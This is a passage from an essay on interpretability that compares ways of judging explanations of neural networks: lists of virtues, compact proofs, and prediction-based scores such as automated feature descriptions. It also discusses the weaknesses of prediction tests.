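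Other researchers want to judge explanations by several qualities at once. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to list the virtues of a good explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different facts. They find compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these virtues into account. But a proof can check only some of the virtues, so it cannot replace the full list. Barez and colleagues consider such frameworks largely conceptual and propose five things to measure, none of which requires a proof: whether an explanation assigns credit to the right parts, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it is stable under irrelevant changes, whether it passes causal tests, and whether people can use it.

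### Scoring explanations by prediction

A simpler standard would ignore mechanisms and ask only whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Barez and colleagues include a measure of this kind:

$$\Pr[\text{correct prediction with the explanation}]-\Pr[\text{correct prediction without it}].$$

Researchers already use an automated version for single features. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on new texts, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

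A prediction test can be applied to any kind of explanation, whether or not others fit equally well, and a plausible but false explanation will usually score badly. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards explanations for being persuasive, and this test would help correct that.

However, people can predict a network's outputs without understanding it, by running a copy. Requiring predictions to take much less work than running the network would rule this out, but the standard would then start to resemble the graded version, with accuracy measured on samples instead of a proved bound. The test also has to include predictions about interventions. Otherwise it can't distinguish someone who knows how an absolute-value network is built from someone who knows only that it outputs the absolute value.

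A high average score can also hide the cases that matter most. Someone who believes the trained ten-weight network always picks the smaller number will predict its answer correctly on nearly every random pair. They will be wrong on exactly the pairs where the network makes a mistake.
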